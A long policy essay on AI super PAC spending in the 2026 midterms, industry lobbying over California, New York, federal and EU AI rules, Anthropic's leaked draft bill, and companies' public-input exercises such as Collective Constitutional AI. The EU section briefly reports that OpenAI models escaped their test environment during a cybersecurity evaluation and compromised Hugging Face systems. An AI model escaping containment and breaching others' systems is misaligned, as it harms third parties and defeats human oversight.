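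Leading the Future's network spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election, putting $4.8 million into supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by 51.1% to 46.7%. The table lists some other competitive races in which at least one of the two networks spent money. The figures come from Sataua and from White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, and include some spending in primaries.

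| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.8 million for the Republican | | Democrat |
| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for the Republican | | Democrat |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for the Republican | | Democrat |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for the Democrat | $857,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
| Alabama 2nd District | | $960,000 for the Republican | Democrat |
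| Colorado 8th District | | $600,000 against the Republican | Democrat |
| Nebraska Senate | | $274,000 for the Republican | Republican |

Republicans lost six of these seven races, including candidates backed by Public First in Florida and Alabama and candidates backed by Leading the Future elsewhere. The candidates' party therefore explains these results better than their positions on AI do. Democrats won control of Congress, and in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm elections*, Zimmermann (2026) interprets the results as a rejection of President Trump's agenda at a time of rising costs and war with Iran.

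A loss also does not prove that the money had no effect. If the $4.8 million had reduced Andrews's lead by two points, Graham would still have lost. The spending could also have hurt Graham by giving Andrews a slogan. It is impossible to tell from one election result which of these happened, if either did.

### The votes on data centres

On the same day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, reflecting concerns about electricity costs, land use and local control, according to Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, also reports that James Talarico, who won Texas's Senate race, had called for ending a state tax exemption for data centres that was projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. The state's new governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called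 for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions.

These votes are strong evidence that the public can control where companies build, but weaker evidence that public opinion can overcome heavy spending, because the $79 million went to races for Congress rather than local measures. On the same day, the side that spent heavily on California's billionaire tax ballot measure won.

### Whether the money failed

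Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). On this view, the money failed because voters had begun to care about AI. Piper (2026) had already argued in June, in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, that the crypto industry's political strategy does not work for AI.

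South Carolina and the data centre votes fit this explanation, but other evidence does not. Rogelberg cites a summer survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although its importance had grown faster than any other issue's. The poll that Miller cited after the election suggests that many more voters cared by November. Still, Curi found that both networks' advertisements largely avoided AI. They mostly didn't present voters with a choice between two AI policies, so the results can't show which policy those voters preferred. Fairshake also lost its biggest race, which the unpopularity of AI cannot explain.

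The money may have mainly affected people who were not on the ballot. Suppose 20 legislators are thinking of proposing strict AI laws, and a super PAC spends $8 million against the first one to do it. If the other 19 then drop the idea, the spending has worked, even if the first one wins. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that these committees partly aim to send a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future's signal is that anyone who pushes for regulation without the industry's input will become a target.

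That signal does not seem to have frightened many candidates away from the subject. Lasher did not avoid it, and Sledge noticed general election candidates competing to appear the stronger supporter of AI regulation. In Colorado's 8th District, Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored what Curi calls the nation's first comprehensive AI bill, unseated a Republican. Losses like Fairshake's in Ohio should make such threats even less frightening. But these candidates were supporting a popular cause in public. Fear of a super PAC is more likely to affect how legislators handle a bill's details, where voters would not notice them giving way.

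A third explanation is that rich donors cancelled one another out. By late June, groups like Public First had spent nearly $28 million and groups like Leading the Future $22 million. But the two sides rarely spent against each other in the same race. Kovacevich knew of no case before New York's 12th District, and the next, in Florida's 25th, involved small amounts. Most of the cancelling would therefore have to come from legislators' expectations, since those who took up AI regulation could now expect a rich ally as well as a rich enemy.

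That gives the public some protection, which exists because people who profit from AI disagree about how governments should regulate it. But it falls short of democratic control, because Public First's donors include the head of a company that would have to follow the rules, and the safeguards he favors may not be the ones voters want. If he and the other donors came to agree with Leading the Future, a legislator who wanted strict rules would face the same threat without Public First's support.

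## The AI industry's influence on AI laws

AI companies and their investors can shape laws without choosing the legislators, by asking for amendments, urging a governor to veto a bill, or pressing Congress to override state laws. By December 2026, California and New York had laws on frontier AI, but Congress had passed none, although most Americans wanted more regulation. Lobbying is part of the reason Congress had not acted, but the industry also failed to get several things it wanted.

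### What the public asks for

In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less (Navigator Research, 2026, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but 61% of the Republicans it polled also wanted more regulation. In another October poll, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a September poll, a smaller share of voters, about half, thought AI was moving too fast (Gold, 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

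The wording of a poll question can make public opinion look more one-sided than it is. *Trump and AI* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?", and 76% chose safety while 12% chose innovation. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, people rated each goal separately. About 80% said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about half said the same of promoting innovation. Many people who choose safety over innovation therefore seem to want both, and might oppose a law that gave up a lot of innovation for a little safety.

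Voters may also not care enough about AI to vote against politicians who ignore their views on it. Navigator found that more Americans wanted Congress and the president to prioritise AI, but they still ranked it behind inflation and the economy. Few respondents in Ortutay and Sanders's poll thought either party was better at handling AI, so a voter who wanted stricter rules had no obvious party to vote for.

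Branham and colleagues found that most popular proposals fail, so Congress's failure to pass a popular law is by itself weak evidence of industry influence. Comparing what companies asked for with what changed in particular laws helps show what the industry achieved.

### Lobbyists, experts and officials

The specialist AI companies began lobbying on a small scale. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Their combined total for 2024 was about half of what Leading the Future's network later spent on one Senate race in South Carolina. Both companies have since spent more on lobbying. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, but that figure also covers lobbying on privacy, competition and social media, and the disclosures do not list AI spending separately.

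Federal lobbying totals also leave out much of what companies do to influence policy. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might capture American regulation. The table shows how many interviews each of the most common channels came up in.

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
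| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Officials' deference to high-status people and firms | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

These counts show which channels experts notice, not how well each one works, and a different 17 experts might have ranked them differently. But several of the channels depend more on knowledge and prestige than on spending, as Culpepper found in his study of takeover rules. *Law Proofing the Future* also predicts that policymakers will rely on the dominant AI companies for expertise.

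Some officials come from the AI industry. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI in 2025. Sriram Krishnan joined the White House from Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders later helped to fund Leading the Future, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, came from the AI company Scale AI. Governments need people who understand the technology, and an official who distrusted regulation before taking office may simply still distrust it. These officials also don't serve the whole industry, since the same administration has been in open conflict with Anthropic.

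### Safety laws in California and New York

In 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required safety testing for AI models that cost more than $100 million to develop. According to Cyprus Mail's *Anthropic supports California AI bill despite ongoing concerns* (2024), developers would also have had to explain how they would switch off a model that went wrong.

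Anthropic asked for major changes to SB 1047. Its letter, discussed in *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, recommended "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Under this approach, the state would no longer decide which precautions companies had to take, but could hold a company responsible if its model caused a catastrophe. Wiener accepted part of this advice and removed a planned government oversight board (Ding, *Anthropic thinks benefits of California's AI bill may outweigh costs*). Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he was not certain (Campus Technology, *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*, 2024).

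OpenAI, Google and Meta still objected, and Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that it regulated models based on their size and cost instead of the risks of their use, and could give the public a false sense of security. Some academics and prominent Democrats in Congress had also opposed it. Newsom may have believed his argument, but California depends on these companies for jobs and tax revenue, and a governor who feared losing them would have had reason to give the same explanation.

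After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and industry experts to recommend a better approach. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on their work and became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. Anthropic was the first large AI company to endorse it. Anthropic (2025) said it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that AI would keep advancing before Washington agreed on any.

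SB 53 required little of the leading companies. A few months earlier, Amodei had pointed out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already published safety policies voluntarily, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The law still matters because the companies could previously stop publishing these policies at any time, and doing so would now be illegal.

New York's RAISE Act also became weaker. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied against it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the ban, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and made most of the text resemble California's law.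 Companies would still have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's.

Hochul had reasons to copy California that had nothing to do with pleasing companies. Similar laws are easier to comply with, and that same month Trump signed an executive order directing federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court. But both states dropped the provisions that would have let the government stop a company from doing something dangerous, and what remains mostly requires disclosure. The changes went so consistently in the direction companies wanted that it would be a coincidence if lobbying had no effect.

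### Federal preemption

Much of the industry wanted Congress to override state AI laws. In 2025 the Senate considered barring states from passing AI laws for ten years. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed the ban. He argued that ten years was too long for a technology that changes so fast and that Congress should set a national transparency standard instead. On 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill.

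Supporters of preemption tried again that December, but Congress passed its annual defence bill without it. Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* also describes disputes over preemption in children's online safety bills.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a shorter freeze of three years in a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. The freeze would have applied only to state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish their safety frameworks. A safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

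Industry, civil society and labour groups all objected to a bipartisan federal AI bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the bill the best federal framework on frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption of state laws.

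Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would have required independent audits and reports of serious incidents, and set national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). By mid-September, eleven AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

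This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that the AI industry can buy the federal laws it wants. Companies and investors with enormous resources asked for federal preemption of state AI laws for a year and a half and did not get it. State politicians of both parties wanted to keep their powers, child-safety groups feared losing existing protections, and companies disagreed about what they wanted.

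However, the industry's opponents had no federal safety law either, and blocking a law is easier than passing one. The deadlock left companies facing only the states' disclosure rules, so those that disliked regulation could be fairly content with it.

Events may have changed federal AI policy more than money did. Bullock writes that Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI, and traces a remarkable shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's unprecedented hacking abilities. Anthropic's lobbyists had presumably been describing such dangers for years, but the company caused the shift by building an alarming model.

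### Delays to the European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, goes much further than the American state laws. Its requirements take effect in stages. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. That November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 until as late as December 2027. It proposed a longer delay for AI built into regulated products.

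The proposal gave the companies much of what they wanted, but some national governments also favoured a delay, and the Commission worried that Europe was falling behind economically. The technical standards that companies would use to comply were also late, though this reason is not fully independent of the industry, because companies' experts help write them.

The proposed delay applied to the rules for high-risk uses, not the separate rules for general-purpose models. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and compromised some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes how OpenAI told both the public and the EU's AI regulators. LawAI doubts that the Act will reliably require such reports, but in this case European regulators at least learned of a dangerous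 failure at an American company.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Bills seldom get much publicity in their early stages, so outsiders rarely see exactly what a company asks legislators for. On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one.

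Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that these terms might make it harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. The court would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer and users, but the bill did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the bill also barred state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

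Anthropic had publicly asked for more. The table compares the leaked bill with the policy framework Anthropic published in June, as described in The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

| Subject | Public framework, June 2026 | Leaked bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | A system for rating and assigning them, so that companies can't pick the most lenient | No licences or standards; evaluators certify themselves |
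| Blocking a dangerous model | The regulator has the authority | The Commerce Department must win a court case |
| State laws | Congress should override them only with rules at least as strict | Overrides laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the bill was a translation of the June framework for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* but finds it unsatisfactory. He takes the bill, even as a starting point for negotiation, as a sign that Anthropic would accept terms he considers unacceptable.

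Profit or fear of the government, or both, may have motivated the weaker terms. Hashim describes Anthropic as protecting itself after a capricious administration targeted it, and a court hearing is a reasonable safeguard against officials who might block a model to punish its maker. But fear of the government doesn't explain why evaluators should be able to certify themselves.

Within four days of the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on preemption, which Cimino admitted was "not precise enough". Public criticism can evidently change what a rich company asks for, but in this case it did so only because someone gave the bill to a journalist.

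### The bills before Congress

By early December, Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI, all stricter than Anthropic's leaked bill. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
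| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Safety rules | Models must meet government standards | Companies need approval before releasing a model | No binding federal standards |
| Republican support | One sponsor | None | None formally |

Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt, or override, stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call the disappearance of preemption a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Obernolte, who sponsored the original FRONTIER Act, had not sponsored the new version.

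The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would make developers liable when their models do unintended things that harm other people, and let the government limit how fast a company increases its models' capabilities. Most of its requirements would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately.

The Trump administration had meanwhile begun to control releases without a new law. Hashim and colleagues say that the MONITOR Act would in effect make the administration's current approach official, and that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. This is not what one would expect if the industry had captured the government. But an approach that rests on an administration's discretion can end when that administration leaves office, and voters and courts have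 less to hold the government to than they would under a statute.

### Two kinds of regulatory capture

Several AI companies now say they want binding rules. At the end of November, Amodei called for laws requiring risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators inside AI companies, and for government authority to block dangerous training or releases. He also wanted companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. But he rejected a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people.

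Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that large companies with a single family of models can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while businesses that build many small custom models cannot.

An industry can capture regulation by weakening the rules or by supporting strict rules that hurt its competitors more. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed worried mainly about weaker rules. Critics of the leaked bill accused Anthropic of weakening the rules, while Sacks accused Amodei of supporting strict ones to hurt competitors. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that lawyers, health care companies and others whose work AI threatens could also use an AI regulator to protect themselves from competition.

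Sacks's objection is strong against rules for every model but much weaker against rules for only the few largest developers. Suppose compliance costs $20 million a year. That is 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but 40% for one that earns $50 million. If the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, as the Great American AI Act's requirements for large developers would have done, the smaller company pays nothing, and no company that has to comply pays more than 4% of its revenue.

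Even rules that exempt small companies could help the leading developer. If every frontier developer has to wait 90 days between models, the leader keeps its lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei first proposed slowing the AI race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, supports regulation but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

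A company's private requests to legislators are better evidence of which of these motives it has than its public statements, because a company with any of them could publicly ask for regulation. A company that wants weak rules will ask legislators for less than it asks for in public, as Anthropic did in the leaked bill. If Anthropic's next draft restores the promises in the June framework and adds Amodei's November proposals, Cimino's explanation will look much more believable.

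A company that wants rules to hurt its rivals will prefer requirements that it already meets. Anthropic had already published a safety policy when it supported SB 53, so its support is weak evidence that it was acting in the public interest. Supporting the SAFE AI Act's liability rules would be stronger evidence, because the companies whose models do the most would probably face the most lawsuits. Supporting a strict law that let competitors catch up would also be stronger evidence.

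The timing of a company's support also matters, because a company risks little by asking for regulation while Congress seems unlikely to pass any. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described the industry's warnings as meeting political intransigence in Washington, and VandeHei and Allen found no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first appeal in September. Some politicians had also grown tired of AI leaders, who were becoming a serious political liability according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). When a strict bill comes close to passing, companies will have to choose between defending the parts that cost them money and quietly asking for amendments.

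Political donations can also contradict public statements. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In 2025 Brockman helped fund Leading the Future's campaign for light regulation, yet by November 2026 he was calling for limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind as AI became more powerful. Any further donations he makes to the super PAC will be public and should help show whether he has.

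## What AI companies' public-input exercises asked and changed

If AI companies had to follow the results of their public-input exercises, people could control part of what AI does without first getting a law past the industry's lobbyists. The main exercises since 2023 have changed a few of the rules companies write for their models. None let the public decide how fast a company should develop AI, whether it should release a model, or who should own the company and share its profits.

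### OpenAI's grants for democratic experiments

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. Its announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023), defines a democratic process as one in which a broadly representative group discusses a question and then decides it. But OpenAI said the experiments would not be binding, "at least for now", and that finding better methods mattered more than the answers.

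OpenAI suggested questions such as when a chatbot should give medical advice or offer emotional support, and teams could also write their own. It limited the grants to questions about how models behave, because it could test a modified model against the original. It acknowledged that a democratic process could also consider AI's economic effects and who benefits from them. In the same announcement, OpenAI called for strong public oversight of decisions about deploying the most powerful systems, but the grants did not cover those decisions.

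A committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts chose the ten teams from nearly 1,000 applicants, and each team had to involve at least 500 people. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) reports that one team looked for rules that people with opposing politics could all support. Every guideline the team produced with American participants, including one on vaccine information, had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents.

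The teams also ran into problems that any later exercise would face. Public opinion changed often, sometimes from day to day. Some teams found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists tended to approve more of how models behaved. A company that recruits participants online may therefore overestimate how much the public approves of its models' behavior.

In a related exercise in June 2023, OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, surveyed 1,000 Americans about how to rank competing values such as honesty and harmlessness. According to a speech published by PDIS, a digital innovation office in Taiwan's government, their answers set the agenda for an online forum that followed. This gave the public some control over which values were discussed, but the subject was still how a model should behave.

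### Collective Constitutional AI, step by step

Anthropic went further later that year by training a model on what the public asked for. It trains its Claude models partly on a constitution, a set of principles its employees had written for how the models should behave. For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a different constitution.

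A survey company recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. The organizers accepted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in earlier trials had submitted confused or irrelevant statements. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) assumed in *Collective Constitutional AI*, their paper on the experiment, that this screening would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT. But many people who have heard of ChatGPT never discuss it, and AI may affect them just as much.

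Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements. They started with 21 sample statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution, and could add their own after voting on at least 30. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements that were duplicate, offensive, irrelevant or impossible to implement through training, which left 275. One rejected statement would have barred people with a criminal record from using AI. Who may use AI is a political question that a legislature could reasonably debate but a chatbot's constitution could not settle.

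Next, an algorithm sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, one of them nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement received a score for its support across both groups:

Group-aware consensus = share of group A that agreed × share of group B that agreed

The organizers kept the statements that scored above 0.723. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller group agreed with a statement, about 83% of all participants would support it, but it would score only 0.57 and fail. To pass, a statement needed support from at least 72.3% of each group.

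The legal paper *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the experiment as promising but warns that it involved a kind of majority rule. The scoring protected the smaller group more than majority rule would have, but it didn't give that extra protection to minorities within either group. It also removed most of the disagreements. One rejected statement put the common good above individual rights, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. A democracy needs a way to decide such questions when people disagree, but this method left them out of the constitution.

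Huang and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.723 so that the public's constitution would contain 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's, because they knew their training method worked with a document of that length. They combined similar statements and reworded them as instructions for comparing two responses. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

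An AI grader judged which of two responses better fitted a principle, and Anthropic trained the model on these judgements. The company trained a second model in the same way using its own constitution, so any systematic difference between the two models should come from the principles.

### How the public's model differed

The two constitutions shared about half of their concepts. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. It also more often described what the model should do, whereas Anthropic's concentrated on what the model should avoid.

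The resulting models were similar in most respects. The table gives some of the results that Huang and colleagues report.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language | 72.3% correct | 72.4% correct |
| School mathematics | 85.6% correct | 85.2% correct |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6.0 (± 9.1) | 8.0 (± 9.2) |
| Social bias, in nine categories | Lower in all nine | Higher in all nine |

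The improvement on social bias was small but consistent, though especially large for disability, which fits the public's emphasis on accessibility. The public's model was also more likely to answer factual questions that some people consider controversial. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it gave evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

On political surveys, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of Americans across the political spectrum. Huang and colleagues think this was because the model more often declined to give a political opinion. If so, it was following the public's request for impartiality. People may not want a chatbot to express the political opinions they hold, so a company cannot learn how they want it to behave just by surveying those opinions.

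Although the experiment did not directly measure how faithfully either model followed its constitution, it showed that behaviour also depends on technical choices that the participants never voted on. Early versions of both models put so much emphasis on harmlessness that they could answer "hey" with an apology for their previous responses. Anthropic fixed this by changing how much weight the training gave to harmlessness. It also doubted that its own team could have trained the models without close help from the people who invented the method. A public body that wrote its own constitution would probably need the company's cooperation to put it into practice.

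### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI publishes its rules for model behaviour in the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes early pilot studies with about 1,000 people as preparation for wider public input. In August 2025, OpenAI published the results of another exercise of about the same size.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. All could read English. OpenAI chose prompts on sensitive subjects and gave participants four possible responses to each. Participants ranked the responses, explained their choices, and rated or proposed criteria for a good answer. Unlike the participants in Anthropic's experiment, they did not vote on one another's proposals.

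OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. That figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches people's preferences, because OpenAI had previously trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, and some of the agreement could come from that training.

The agreement also doesn't show that these people influenced the Model Spec, because OpenAI wrote it before asking them. As in the American studies of public opinion, the disagreements are more informative.

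Researchers and AI models turned some of the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI then reviewed internally. The company adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also warned that it was less likely to change the rules with the most authority, which users and developers cannot override.

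According to LLMBase's short news summary, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models could produce political content for a broad audience on any topic. Participants also supported allowing political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a huge scale. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults, which participants had supported.

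OpenAI may have been right to refuse to allow tailored political content. The participants judged single responses, so they had little reason to consider what would happen if a campaign generated millions of them. Since AI can out-persuade professional canvassers in conversation, voters might prefer the stricter rule after discussing those risks. OpenAI could have tested this by explaining its concern to the participants and asking again. It decided alone instead, so participants influenced the wording of a rule but not one of the main points on which they disagreed with the company.

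In January 2026 OpenAI released more of what the participants had written. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes a data set of about 15,000 criteria for judging responses to 986 prompts. For a question about universal basic income, for example, participants wanted evidence from real trials and arguments on both sides. One version keeps all the usable criteria, including conflicting ones, and another keeps up to four compatible criteria for each prompt.

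To test the criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked 982 people to rank new responses. An individual preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria just over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores matched the group's combined ranking more often, in about 75% of comparisons.

Outsiders can use the data to check how well OpenAI's models meet these participants' wishes, which makes it harder for the company to misreport what the participants said. But Hitzig and colleagues state that the criteria represent the participants, not OpenAI, and the release does not commit the company to following the criteria.

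### Forums, dialogues and interviews

Meta allowed more time for discussion. In October 2023, it worked with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab to bring together about 1,500 people from the United States, Brazil, Germany and Spain. Participants read background material, discussed AI chatbots in small online groups and put questions to experts. They answered the same survey before and after, so the organizers could see how their opinions had changed. By the end, most participants accepted humanlike chatbots, provided users know what they are talking to. This method is better than a quick survey for questions about things with drawbacks that are easy to miss, such as tailored political content, but Meta and Stanford still chose the questions.

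The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, which began in 2024, repeatedly survey about 1,000 people from dozens of countries about their experiences of AI and what they want from it. The nonprofit chooses the topics, so the questions can be broader than those a company would ask about its own product. Repeating the survey also helps account for changes in opinion. However, no AI company has to respond to the results.

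Anthropic's largest recent exercise is closer to customer research. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* page describes a March 2026 study in which nearly 81,000 Claude users talked about how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it. They came from 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Participants were users who accepted an invitation, so the study missed people who avoid Claude or never use AI. It had 80 times as many participants as the constitution experiment, but they did not propose or vote on rules.

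The table compares the exercises. No company had promised to follow the results of any of them.

| Exercise | Who chose the questions | Subject | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | OpenAI and the teams | Model behaviour | OpenAI formed a team to continue the work |
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | The organizers, but participants proposed most of the rules | Model behaviour | Anthropic trained a research model |
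| Meta's forum, 2023 | Meta and Stanford | Chatbot behaviour | The organizers published the results |
| Collective alignment, 2025 | OpenAI | Model behaviour | OpenAI changed some rules and rejected or postponed other changes |
| Global Dialogues, from 2024 | The Collective Intelligence Project | Experiences of AI and hopes for it | The nonprofit publishes the results |
| Anthropic's interviews, 2026 | Anthropic | Uses of AI, hopes and fears | Anthropic published the findings |

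Rules about how a model handles political content or medical advice affect millions of conversations, and without public input a company might write them to suit itself. But these rules have little effect on how much wealth and power the company accumulates. Its chatbot could follow every rule the public proposed while the company grew richer and lobbied against AI laws.

### What the companies' current rules owe to the public

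OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) attributes many changes in the Model Spec to public feedback, including "deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs". It does not separate the effect of those efforts from that of feedback forms and published criticism. OpenAI says it is still investing in collective alignment. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, and staff from several departments approve the final version.

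Anthropic's current constitution, from January 2026, is less visibly connected to public input. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) thank Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers in *Claude's Constitution*, and list several Claude models among the authors. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* reports that the company consulted outside experts. The law professor Gilad Abiri points out that the constitution never refers to the 2023 experiment.

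*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) concludes that one part of Anthropic showed that democratic input works and another part ignored the evidence, which is a little too harsh. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that it had added a principle on respecting disability rights, taken from the experiment. The new constitution also explains Anthropic's reasons at length instead of listing short principles, so the public's statements would not fit into it easily. Still, Anthropic could have used what it learned in 2023 to ask the public about a draft of the new document.

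### Participation without power

Critics argue that exercises like these can make a company's decisions look democratic while the company keeps all its power. Abiri argues that publishing a company's principles makes them transparent but not legitimate, because the public did not authorize the company to decide them. *The urban right to AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about participation in AI generally, arguing that experts define the problem, choose how to measure success and control later changes, while the public gives feedback "without decision rights".

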